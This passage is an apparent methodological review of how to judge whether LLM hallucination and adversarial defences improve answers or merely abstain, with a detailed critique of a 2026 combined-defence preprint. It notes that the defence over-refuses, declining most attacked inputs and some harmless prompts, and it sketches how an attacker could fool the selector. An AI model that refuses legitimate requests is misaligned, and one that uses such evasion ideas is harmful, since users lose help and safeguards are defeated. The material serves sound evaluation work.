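In free text, a model can also abstain by leaving things out. When Chen and colleagues asked for biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of factual claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Hallucination fell sharply, with unsupported claims dropping from about 21 to 5, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The free-text equivalent of forced answering would be to ask both models for the same specific facts and count each omission as a declined question.

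### Comparing models at equal coverage

Forced answering cannot show whether a defence is needed to get the benefit of abstention. An undefended model might withhold its errors just as well if somebody gave it a confidence threshold. Researchers can test this as follows:

1. Measure the defended model's coverage, say 70%.
2. Have the undefended model answer every question, and give each answer a confidence score.
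3. Keep the 70% of answers with the highest scores and withhold the rest.
4. Compare the two models' error rates on the questions they answered.

Risk is the error rate on answered questions, or 1 minus answered-only accuracy. Repeating the procedure with different thresholds gives a risk–coverage curve. A better system has lower risk at each level of coverage.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why models have to be compared at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, and the second 8%. But the second model might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

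If the original model answers everything, the share of questions it gets wrong changes as follows:

errors after = errors before − (errors corrected − correct answers broken) − errors withheld.

When coverage is fixed, the number of withheld answers is also fixed. Errors can then fall only if the model's answers improve or if more of the answers it withholds would have been wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used this to study three methods that train models to abstain. R-Tuning uses the model's own statements of certainty. TruthRL gives +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors. UCPO adjusts its rewards during training. The researchers applied each method to three models with 7–8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They also tested the original models at the same coverage, with a threshold on a confidence score from a small classifier that reads the model's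 internal state.

They also tested their own method, TAPS, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then adds the same kind of threshold. The table shows the average percentage of answered questions each system got wrong.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own error rate | Original model with threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
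| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original models when the original models used a threshold to withhold uncertain answers. Comparing the two methods with original models that answered every question could have hidden this, because withholding uncertain answers lowers the error rate under any of these methods.

TruthRL beat the original models by 4.5 points. To find out why, the researchers compared the questions each system declined. About 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had answered incorrectly. When the original model declined questions using a threshold on the average probability of its answer's tokens, the figure was 59.5%. With a threshold on semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how widely their meanings differ, it was 84.6%. TruthRL was therefore no better than a strong threshold at choosing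 what to withhold, and its remaining advantage came from better answers.

A weak confidence score for the undefended model can therefore make a defence look better than it is. The defended model's score also needs checking, because training can make confidence scores less informative. Training Llama for accuracy often made its own confidence signals less informative, even though its answers became more accurate. The small classifier's scores stayed more informative because Zhang and colleagues retrained it for each version of the model.

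If a model has learned to abstain, a threshold can only reduce its coverage, so its curve stops at the coverage it has without one. To compare it with an undefended model at higher coverage, researchers would again have to force it to answer.

### Following each question

Totals can hide changes that cancel out. A three-by-three table avoids this by recording what happened to each question before and after the defence.

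| Before the defence | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Broken | Correct answer lost |
| Wrong | Corrected | Still wrong | Error withheld |
| Declined | Newly right | New error | Still declined |

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and two different defences each leave it with 55 right, 15 wrong and 30 declined. The totals are identical, but the changes behind them could be very different:

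| What happened to the question | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 55 | 45 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | 3 |
| Right → declined | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong → declined | 25 | 18 |

Defence A only withholds answers. Defence B corrects ten errors but loses more of the answers the model already had right. With a better rule for abstaining, defence B might become more useful than defence A.

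Some of these changes may be due to chance. A language model often picks its words at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Running the undefended model twice shows how many answers change without any defence. Defence B corrected ten answers and broke three, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. An experiment this small would therefore give weak evidence that defence B improves answers.

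The table also can't show what the defended model would have answered on the questions it declined. If forced to answer, it might now get some of the 18 "wrong → declined" questions right. Adding those forced answers to the table would separate the errors it avoided by declining from the correct answers it withheld.

### Crossing the defence with abstention

A defence often combines several parts, so comparing the complete system with an undefended model cannot show which part helped. A factorial experiment tests each part with and without the other. For a defence that might improve features and also abstain, the results on 100 clean inputs could look like this:

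| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Abstention only | 55 | 15 | 30 | 78.6% |
| Feature defence only | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62.0% |
| Both | 57 | 13 | 30 | 81.4% |

The complete system scores 21.4 points higher than the undefended model. Abstention alone accounts for 18.6 of those points, and the feature defence alone raises accuracy by 2 points. In this example, the feature defence improves the model's answers, but by about a tenth of the 21.4-point difference.

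The experiment should also test the same four versions on attacked inputs. If abstention alone protects the model as well as the complete system does, blocking answers explains the apparent robustness. The feature defence might still help by making the model's confidence more informative under attack, in which case abstention would help more when the feature defence is on.

All four versions need the same starting model, training data and amount of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can raise accuracy and remove abstention by itself, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. If only the defended version is fine-tuned, the experiment can't separate the effect of the defence from that of the fine-tuning.

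A defence that lowers the model's confidence will make it decline more often at the same abstention threshold, even if its answers do not change. Testing at a common threshold shows what users would experience, while adjusting the thresholds so that the models answer the same share of questions isolates the quality of the answers. Researchers should choose the thresholds on separate questions, because otherwise they could pick the ones that happen to suit the test.

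TAPS comes close to this design. It turned accuracy training on and off while keeping the starting model and the method of selecting answers the same. In 90 comparisons at equal coverage, accuracy training lowered the error rate 81 times, by 3.55 points on average. This shows that the design can detect better answers, although the study included no adversarial defence or attacked inputs.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain and a separate gate, each alone, both together, and with neither. The gate gives each response three scores from 0 to 1: agreement between repeated answers, stability when someone rewords the question, and overlap with the supplied text. It blocks the response if the three add up to less than 1.35. The table gives the percentage of 50 test items on which the model hallucinated.

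| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

Hintsanen concludes that combining the instruction and the gate helps control hallucination. On these items, though, adding the gate did not improve on the instruction alone for the two GPT-4o models, and it prevented only one more error in 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Without the instruction-only results, readers might have credited the gate with the whole improvement. The gate helped GPT-3.5-turbo much more on a separate set of questions with no supporting text, raising abstention from 62% to 100%. Both components work by making the system decline to answer, so neither could have corrected a wrong answer.

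### Treating declined answers as missing data

Sometimes researchers can see only the answers a system chose to give, perhaps because a company controls the model. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat the declined answers as missing data and estimate the classifier's counterfactual score, which is how well it would have done without the option to abstain. When the score is accuracy, forced answering measures the same quantity directly.

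Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The system answers 45 of the easy questions and gets 36 right (80%), and answers 10 of the hard ones and gets 3 right (30%). Its answered-only accuracy is 39 out of 55, or 71%. If it had to answer every question and its accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would get 40 easy questions and 15 hard ones right, for a forced accuracy of 55%.

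This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that scores are "missing at random", meaning that among otherwise identical inputs, abstention is independent of whether the hidden answer is correct. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds for a classifier if the test data are independent of its training data, because the classifier receives the input but not the correct label. Their proof treats the hidden prediction as fixed for a given input.

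A language model that samples its answers may violate this assumption. Suppose it writes an answer, checks it and withholds it if it looks doubtful. On the same question, it might give a correct answer in one run and withhold a wrong one in the next. The answers it gives would then be more accurate than the ones it withholds, even on the same question.

The other assumption is positivity, which requires every input to have some chance of receiving an answer. A fixed confidence threshold violates positivity because it always blocks the same inputs. The data then don't show how the system would have answered them, and those hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. A system that answers a small random sample of low-confidence inputs would satisfy positivity, but this may be unacceptable where errors are dangerous.

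To use more information than a division into easy and hard questions, Choe and colleagues take the average over all inputs of

m(x) + z × (s − m(x)) / g(x).

Here m(x) is the predicted accuracy on an input x, and g(x) is the estimated chance that the system answers it. If the system answered, z is 1 and s is its actual score. If it abstained, z is 0, so the second term is also 0. The second term corrects errors in the predictions, and dividing by g(x) gives more weight to answered inputs of a kind the system usually declines.

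In one simulation, two classifiers were 86% and 81% accurate on the inputs they answered, but would have been 86% and 74% accurate if they had answered every input. With flexible models for m and g, the method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between the latter two accuracies about 5% of the time, as intended. With simple linear models, they missed it every time, so the method is reliable only when m and g are estimated well.

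A test on images more directly addressed the problem of separating abstention from better answers. The researchers compared two systems that used the same image classifier but different confidence thresholds. The stricter system scored 0.06 higher on the images it answered, but its coverage was 20 points lower. The interval for the estimated difference without abstention was −0.005 to 0.018, which includes the true value of zero. The method worked here even though fixed thresholds violate positivity, but it may not work elsewhere.

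### What can be known without any assumptions?

If nothing is known about the declined answers, the three outcomes still put limits on forced accuracy. Let q be the unknown share of the declined questions that the model would have got right. If its other answers stay the same, then

forced accuracy = c + a × q.

Since q is between 0 and 1, forced accuracy is between c and c + a. For the Binary RAR model on PopQA, that range is 18.0% to 73.2%. Measured forced accuracy was 20.6%, close to the bottom of the range, but the three outcomes alone are not enough to determine that.

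One further assumption narrows the range a lot. If the model would do no better on the questions it declines than on those it answers, q is at most c / (c + e). Substituting this gives

c + a × c / (c + e) = c / (c + e),

because a + c + e = 1. Answered-only accuracy therefore becomes the upper limit, which for the same model is 40.2%.

These limits can occasionally prove that a defence made a model's answers better or worse. Suppose the undefended model answers every question and gets 60% right. If the defended model gets 63% of all questions right and declines 10%, its forced accuracy (its accuracy if it had to answer every question) must be at least 63%, so its answers have improved. If it gets 55% right and declines 30%, its forced accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, which is inconclusive. If it gets 45% right and declines 10%, its answers have become worse, because it would reach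 only 55% even if it answered all the declined questions correctly.

When the undefended model also declines questions, the defended model's lower limit has to exceed the undefended model's upper limit to show that its answers are better. Sampling error makes all these limits less certain. Accuracy under forced answering can also fall slightly outside the limits if the prompt changes the answers. For example, the original Qwen3-8B got 20.2% of PopQA right under forced answering, just below its lower limit of 20.4%.

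### Prompts that create abstention

The answer options in a test can distort a comparison. The multiple-choice questions in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* included an "I don't know" option, and many tests of abstention do something similar. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that such an option can itself produce much of the abstention.

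One experiment tested three models on 1,000 logic problems from two datasets, all with a definite answer of true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the datasets.

The meaning of the extra option had little effect on how often the models chose it. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the share of problems on which they did so by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

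Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that could solve about a third of these problems and guessed on the rest would get the same score. But the models had scored about 79% on all the problems before the option was added, so the ones they abstained on were harder than average. The option seems to have led the models to abstain both on problems they could solve and on some where they were really uncertain.

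The effect depends on the format of the test. Including the option to abstain in ordinary four-answer multiple-choice questions made little difference, but presenting the logic problems in that style did not remove the effect. Researchers therefore can't assume that an abstention rate measured on one test will apply to another.

A comparison has to give the defended and undefended models the same answer options and the same instructions about uncertainty. Otherwise, the effect of a different prompt could be mistaken for an effect of the defence. Running both models with and without the option to decline to answer would also show whether the defence changes how strongly a model responds to that option.

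### Scores that count abstention as success

Any single score assigns a value to abstentions. Zhang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate treats it like a right one. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway between the two. The choice of score can therefore change a defence's ranking even if all its answers stay the same.

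Better answers are harder to tell from fewer answers when a test includes unanswerable questions. Wen and colleagues divide the results of such tests into five groups: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions, and answers and abstentions on questions that call for abstention. A common measure of overall accuracy is the share of all questions that receive either a right answer or a correct abstention. If most questions call for abstention, a system can do well on this measure by abstaining every time.

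In Hintsanen's main test, the correct response to 40 of the 50 items was to abstain. A program that always declined would have scored 80%, higher than any of the three models scored without a defence (50–70%) and the same as GPT-4o-mini with the gate. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined system scored 98% by giving 9 right answers and 40 correct abstentions, so its score shows very little about how well it answers questions.

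A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no supporting text. Abstaining was the only correct response, and any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. The three models scored 0% without a defence, because they answered every question, and 98–100% with the gate. Hintsanen states that the test measures abstention rather than factual accuracy, but a reader who saw only "100% correct on questions from TruthfulQA" could easily think the models had answered the questions correctly.

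The design of the gate also helps explain this result. When a question has no supporting text, the overlap score is always 0, so the other two scores must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. The gate therefore requires much more consistency on these questions than on ones that come with a text.

Partial credit can cause a milder version of the same problem. KGHaluBench awards up to three points for the facts in a response and one point for an abstention. Its main accuracy score, which also adjusts slightly for difficulty, was 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Abstentions contributed about 10 points to Llama's score and less than 1 to Gemma's, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Robertson and colleagues' choice to reward models for expressing uncertainty is reasonable, but the resulting score measures more than correct answers.

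### A minimal reporting protocol

An experiment on whether a defence improves answers or only reduces their number should include at least the following:

1. **The comparison.** Test the defended model against an undefended one with the same starting weights and fine-tuning data, on the same questions, with the same prompts and answer options. If the defence has several parts, test each part alone.
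2. **All outcomes.** Give the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers out of all questions asked. Report safety refusals and unreadable output separately from "I don't know", and keep clean inputs separate from attacked ones.
3. **Unanswerable questions.** Report results on these separately, along with the score that a system would get by always declining. For answerable questions, give the share that the model declined.
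4. **Forced accuracy.** Report it for both models, with the share of questions that they still declined. If forcing answers is impossible, give the limits c and c + a.
5. **Equal coverage.** Compare error rates at the defended model's coverage, using a strong confidence score for the undefended model and a threshold chosen on other questions.
6. **Changes by question.** Publish the three-by-three table, and a second one for two runs of the undefended model to show how much changes by chance.

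## Did a combined defence published in 2026 reduce hallucination?

The combined defence of Abouzaid and colleagues reduced hallucination in the sense that it gave fewer wrong answers than an undefended model on all four of its main tests. On two of the tests, however, it gave about as many correct answers as one of its components did alone, or fewer, and its advantage over that component came from declining to answer some questions. On the other two, it seems to have answered more questions correctly, probably by choosing among the answers of several models.

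In a June 2026 preprint, Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that their defences "actively reduce hallucination" through structural features and learned abstention. Their results are fairly informative about abstention but much less so about structural features.

### Three components and a selector

The defence has three components, all built on Llama 3 8B. The entropy component refuses to answer when the entropy of the model's output is too high. The uncertainty component can also refuse, using a certainty score like R-Tuning's. The geometric component removes a dominant direction, as PuRe does, and answers every input.

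A selector decides how to use them. For each input, it receives 31 numbers:

| Group | How many | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | Word count, share of capital letters |
| Entropy | 6 | Entropy, distance from the threshold |
| Uncertainty | 7 | Probability of "I am sure", margin from the decision boundary |
| Dataset | 5 | One indicator for each main test, and one for "other" |
| Agreement | 4 | Whether the components agree, highest confidence |
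| Geometry | 3 | How much of the vector the removal deleted |

Abouzaid and colleagues built two versions of the defence. With hard routing, the selector picks one component's output for each input. With soft weighting, it averages the components' outputs. Suppose the three components give a claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 of being true. Routing to the first gives "true", while an equal average of 0.47 gives "false". Hard routing does better when the selector can tell which component to trust. Abouzaid and colleagues found that hard routing usually did better.

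### The reported scores

The main tests are FEVER (fact-checking), HotpotQA (multi-step questions), CSQA (common sense) and SIQA (social situations). The table shows the reported accuracy on clean inputs, with the refusal rate in brackets where the preprint gives one.

| System | FEVER | HotpotQA | CSQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.76 | 44.00 | 68.14 | 52.60 |
| Entropy component | 59.75 | 46.60 | 78.50 | 64.30 |
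| Uncertainty component | 64.48 | 69.10 | 75.10 | 70.10 |
| Geometric component | 81.65 | 79.26 | 78.62 | 79.99 |
| FreeLB | 76.33 | 46.77 | 74.11 | 82.14 |
| Soft weighting | 81.13 (28.72) | 83.51 (11.78) | 88.78 (11.22) | 90.63 (9.37) |
| Hard routing | 95.10 (14.11) | 88.02 (22.15) | 89.35 (0.08) | 91.61 (0.31) |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 43.34 points, which is the difference on FEVER between 95.10% accuracy with hard routing and 51.76% for the undefended model. (The gain on HotpotQA is slightly larger, at 44.02 points.) The two accuracies are calculated over different sets of questions. The undefended model answered every question, so its accuracy covers all of them, but hard routing refused 14.11% of the questions and its accuracy covers only the rest.

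The entropy and uncertainty components have the same problem, and readers can't correct for it because the preprint lists their refusal rates on clean inputs as "TBC". The uncertainty component's 69.10% on HotpotQA could be based on nearly all the questions or on a small, easy fraction of them.

### Counting every question

Multiplying each system's accuracy by its coverage gives the share of all questions it answered correctly, which allows a fair comparison. On FEVER, hard routing answered 85.89% of the questions and got 95.10% of those right, or 81.7% of all questions. The next table shows the percentage of questions each system got right, got wrong and declined, assuming that every refusal rate is a percentage.

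| System | FEVER | HotpotQA | CSQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.8 / 48.2 / 0 | 44.0 / 56.0 / 0 | 68.1 / 31.9 / 0 | 52.6 / 47.4 / 0 |
| Geometric component | 81.7 / 18.3 / 0 | 79.3 / 20.7 / 0 | 78.6 / 21.4 / 0 | 80.0 / 20.0 / 0 |
| Soft weighting | 57.8 / 13.5 / 28.7 | 73.7 / 14.5 / 11.8 | 78.8 / 10.0 / 11.2 | 82.1 / 8.5 / 9.4 |
| Hard routing | 81.7 / 4.2 / 14.1 | 68.5 / 9.3 / 22.2 | 89.3 / 10.6 / 0.1 | 91.3 / 8.4 / 0.3 |

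On FEVER, hard routing and the geometric component labelled the same share of claims correctly. The 13-point advantage in reported accuracy comes from abstention, at least in aggregate. Abstaining is still useful, because the share of wrong labels fell from about 18% to 4% with no net loss of correct ones.

Hard routing had 4.21% wrong. A system that took the geometric component's answers and withheld 14.11% of them, all errors, would have had 4.24% wrong. Such near-perfect selection would be surprising, because methods that train a model to abstain have typically lost a correct answer for every one or two errors they avoided. The selector may instead have corrected some answers by routing them to another component while withholding a similar number of correct ones. Telling which happened would require a record of the outcome for each question.

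The HotpotQA result looks more like ordinary abstention. Compared with the geometric component alone, hard routing avoided about 11 errors per 100 questions but also lost about 11 correct answers. The geometric component alone would therefore be better for someone who needs as many right answers as possible, while someone for whom errors do more harm than missing answers might prefer the routed system.

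Hard routing barely beat the geometric component on HotpotQA even before counting the refusals, with an F1 score (which balances precision against recall) of 80.68 against 79.45. Abouzaid and colleagues mention that a recent system with no adversarial defence reached 83.9 on the whole test set. They also say that their systems reduce hallucinations "at the expense of some test data recall".

### Better answers on two of the tests

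The CSQA and SIQA results are the best evidence that the combined system answers more accurately. If the refusal rates of 0.08 and 0.31 are percentages, like the others in the same table, hard routing refused almost no questions and answered about 11 percentage points more of them correctly than the geometric component did on both tests. If they are fractions, it refused 8% of CSQA questions and 31% of SIQA questions, and answered 82.2% and 63.2% of all questions correctly. The first reading is more natural, but under the second, the SIQA gain would be a large loss.

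On the first reading, the defence hardly ever abstained, so abstention can't explain the gains. Structural features can't fully explain them either, since the geometric component already had those features when it scored 78.6% and 80.0%. The extra correct answers must come from combining components. For example, if the geometric component gets a question wrong and the uncertainty component gets it right, a good selector can use the correct answer.

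The selector would have to fix half of the geometric component's errors on CSQA, and well over half on SIQA, without making any correct answers wrong. It would have to do this using 31 summary numbers, none of which directly represents what the question asks.

Hard routing's 91.6% on SIQA is also high compared with other work on the same model. *FlexLoRA* (Liu, Si and Jia, 2026) compared ten ways of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for common-sense tasks, and the best scored 81.5% on SIQA, about ten points lower. Choosing among models might be that effective, but a gain this large is reason to check that the selector was not trained on the test questions. A second control would give the same selector three ordinary fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seeds. If it did as well with those, the gain would not be due to the adversarial defences.

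Another problem with the soft-weighting results on these two tests is that accuracy and the refusal rate add up to exactly 100 (88.78 and 11.22 on CSQA, 90.63 and 9.37 on SIQA). There is no reason they should if accuracy covers only the answered questions. One possible explanation is that the refusal column contains the error rate, in which case soft weighting got 88.8% of CSQA right. Another is that accuracy covers all questions and the system made no errors on the ones it answered, which is hard to believe. If the preprint describes the numbers correctly, soft weighting got only 78.8% of CSQA right, about the same as the geometric component.

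### Did structural features raise clean accuracy?

The geometric component never declines to answer, so its gains over the undefended model must come from giving different answers. These gains are large (30 points on FEVER, 35 on HotpotQA, 10 on CSQA and 27 on SIQA), which seems to favour the structural-features explanation.

Yet FreeLB, which removes no directions, gained almost 25 points on FEVER and beat the geometric component on SIQA. In earlier experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, FreeLB usually scored about one point higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and PuRe usually scored one or two points lower. Both gained more than 20 points here, probably because they share something the undefended model lacks, most likely fine-tuning on the task.

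Fine-tuning alone can produce scores like these. In the *FlexLoRA* comparison, Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% on SIQA after standard LoRA fine-tuning with no defence, and *Echo-LoRA* (2026) cites another team's figure of 79.9%. The geometric component scored 79.99%, so removing the dominant direction may have added nothing on SIQA. The undefended model's 52.6% may be what Llama 3 8B scores without training on the task.

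Comparisons across papers are only suggestive, because how a test scores answers can affect the result more than the training does. *ScaLoRA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B using LoRA with the same rank, training on SIQA alone. The model scored 60.95%, nearly 20 points lower. The test took the option the model gave the highest likelihood as its answer, so the gap may reflect the scoring or the training data.

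The answer format can also make an untrained model seem to know much less than it does. In *ZO-Act* (2026), Llama 3 8B had to write its answers freely. Before fine-tuning, it scored 2.2% on SIQA and 0% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%. Lack of knowledge alone wouldn't put the model that far below chance, so it must have been failing to answer in the form that the scoring required. After fine-tuning with the method proposed in *ZO-Act*, it scored 67.3% on SIQA and 58.4% on WinoGrande. Some of the geometric component's gains could also come from the answer format, especially if the component chose from a fixed list of labels, as PuRe's classifier does, while the undefended model had to write its answer out.

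This explanation fits the HotpotQA results less well. FreeLB gained less than 3 points there and the geometric component gained 35, so if both had the same fine-tuning, fine-tuning can't account for the difference. The difference might instead come from structural features, from how the two systems produced their answers, or from a FreeLB run that went badly.

The preprint doesn't compare the defended model with an undefended Llama 3 8B that has the same training data and output layer but with the removal switched off. In the PuRe experiments that included this kind of control, the removal slightly reduced clean accuracy. If it helped Llama 3 8B, that would be a new result, but the preprint's comparison can't show whether it did.

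### Under attack, the system mostly refuses

For the main attack tests, Abouzaid and colleagues edited the inputs in four ways, including swapping characters and replacing words with synonyms. They report that hard routing raised accuracy on FEVER from 24.46% to 89.38% and cut the attack success rate by 62.27 percentage points. Accuracy again covers only the inputs the system answered, which were few under attack. The next table covers all the attacked inputs, in whole percentages.

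| Test | Undefended: right / wrong | Geometric: right / wrong | Hard routing: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24 / 76 | 76 / 24 | 17 / 2 / 81 |
| HotpotQA | 51 / 49 | 76 / 24 | 8 / 2 / 90 |
| CSQA | 48 / 52 | 71 / 29 | 12 / 2 / 86 |
| SIQA | 41 / 59 | 76 / 24 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

Hard routing almost eliminated wrong answers under attack, but it also gave fewer right answers than the undefended model on every test. This behaviour might suit a moderation system that passes suspicious inputs to a person, but a user whose message contains a typo would want an answer.

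The geometric component's results under attack are more impressive because it kept answering. Its accuracy fell by only 3 to 8 points, while FreeLB's fell by 9 points on FEVER, 17 on SIQA and 52 on CSQA. FreeLB's resulting 22.11% accuracy on CSQA was less than half the undefended model's. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute FreeLB's uneven protection to its training on embedding perturbations, which don't match the text edits it faced. This explanation agrees with the earlier results for BERT.

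These attacks were probably milder than those used to test PuRe. With PuRe, BERT's accuracy on SIQA fell from about 60% to 12% under TextFooler, while here the geometric component's accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. The larger model may explain part of the difference. But if the attackers chose their edits by querying the undefended model and then reused them on the other systems, the edits would also have been poorly suited to fooling the geometric component.

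Several of the attack figures can't be right as described. If a model answers every question, its accuracy and attack success rate, as the preprint defines it, must add up to 100%. They add up to 111% for the undefended model on CSQA and 110% for FreeLB on FEVER. The undefended model also scored higher on HotpotQA under attack (50.99%) than on clean inputs (44.00%), although the attacks were meant to make it fail. Using different samples for different measurements could explain some of this. Until the discrepancies are explained, the broad pattern is more reliable than any single number.

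### What the selector may have known

Hard routing refused 0.08% of clean CSQA inputs and 86% of attacked ones, which suggests that it detects tampering extremely well. However, one of the selector's 31 inputs, in the entropy group, is the "semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs", which measures how far the attack moved the text's meaning. This shift is zero for an unaltered input, so if the selector received it during testing, it could detect an attack by checking whether the number was above zero.

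In real use, the system receives only what the attacker sends, so it cannot compare that input with the original. If the feature was available in the tests, the results overstate how well the defence would detect attacks, and perhaps how rarely it would refuse clean inputs. Rerunning the tests without that feature would show whether the results are overstated.

The five dataset indicators raise a similar concern. If an indicator shows that a question comes from FEVER, the selector can learn which component does best on FEVER without using the content of the question. Abouzaid and colleagues say their features are invariant across domains, which is hard to reconcile with including features that identify the domain.

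The entropy component also needs dataset-specific information. The preprint lists a different threshold for each of the three collections of prompt attacks: 4.60, 2.50 and 0.6709. In nats, these correspond to about 99, 12 and 2 equally likely tokens. The four kinds of text edit raised entropy by only 0.12 to 0.55 on average. The differences between datasets are much larger than the effect of an attack, so a threshold that suits one collection could block nearly everything or nothing in another.

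Entropy also rose less for the most damaging edits. On FEVER, TextBugger, which mixes character and word changes, cut the undefended model's accuracy to 2.4% and raised entropy by 0.30. Character edits cut accuracy to 11.7% and raised entropy by 0.12. TextFooler left accuracy at 35% but raised entropy by 0.55. Entropy is therefore a weaker signal for the edits that reduce accuracy most, which is a good reason to combine it with other signals, as Abouzaid and colleagues do.

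### New subjects and new kinds of attack

Two other tests used subjects that the models had not been trained on. Hard routing scored 92.5% on questions about aerospace engineering and 91.4% on climate science, compared with 49% and 45% for the undefended model. The refusal rates on clean inputs are again "TBC". Hard routing gave more correct answers than the undefended model only if it declined less than about 47% of the aerospace questions and 51% of the climate science questions.

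The aerospace test has only 80 questions, so 92.5% could mean 74 correct answers out of 80, or 37 out of 40 with the other 40 questions refused. The preprint does give refusal rates under attack, where hard routing refused 62% of the aerospace questions and 79% of the climate questions. It correctly answered about 32% of all the aerospace questions and 18% of all the climate questions, compared with 45% and 27% for the undefended model.

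Abouzaid and colleagues also tested the system on prompt injections and jailbreaks without training it on them. Hard routing refused 97% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 86% of the jailbreaks in a collection called DAN. NeMoGuard, an existing detector, did better on DAN (96%) and worse on AdvBench (86%). These rates do not cover harmless requests.

SafeGuard, a set of 10,296 prompts, is more informative because it mixes injections with harmless text. Hard routing caught 90% of the injections and another detector, ProtectAI v1, caught 41%, yet their overall accuracy was almost equal (82.7% and 81.5%). If accuracy counts every prompt, ProtectAI's scores imply that at most 31% of the prompts are injections, so hard routing must have blocked 17–21% of the harmless ones. This estimate is rough because some of the SafeGuard figures are inconsistent. For example, Abouzaid and colleagues say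 NeMoGuard caught most injections but list its refusal rate as 21%.

All these experiments used one base model. Abouzaid and colleagues see no theoretical reason why other models would behave differently, but they leave the test to future work. They also leave open how well the system would withstand an attacker who targets all of it at once. Such an attacker could look for edits that keep entropy low and stated certainty high, so that the selector relies on a component that is wrong. The system would then answer instead of refusing, and most of its protection in the tests came from refusing.
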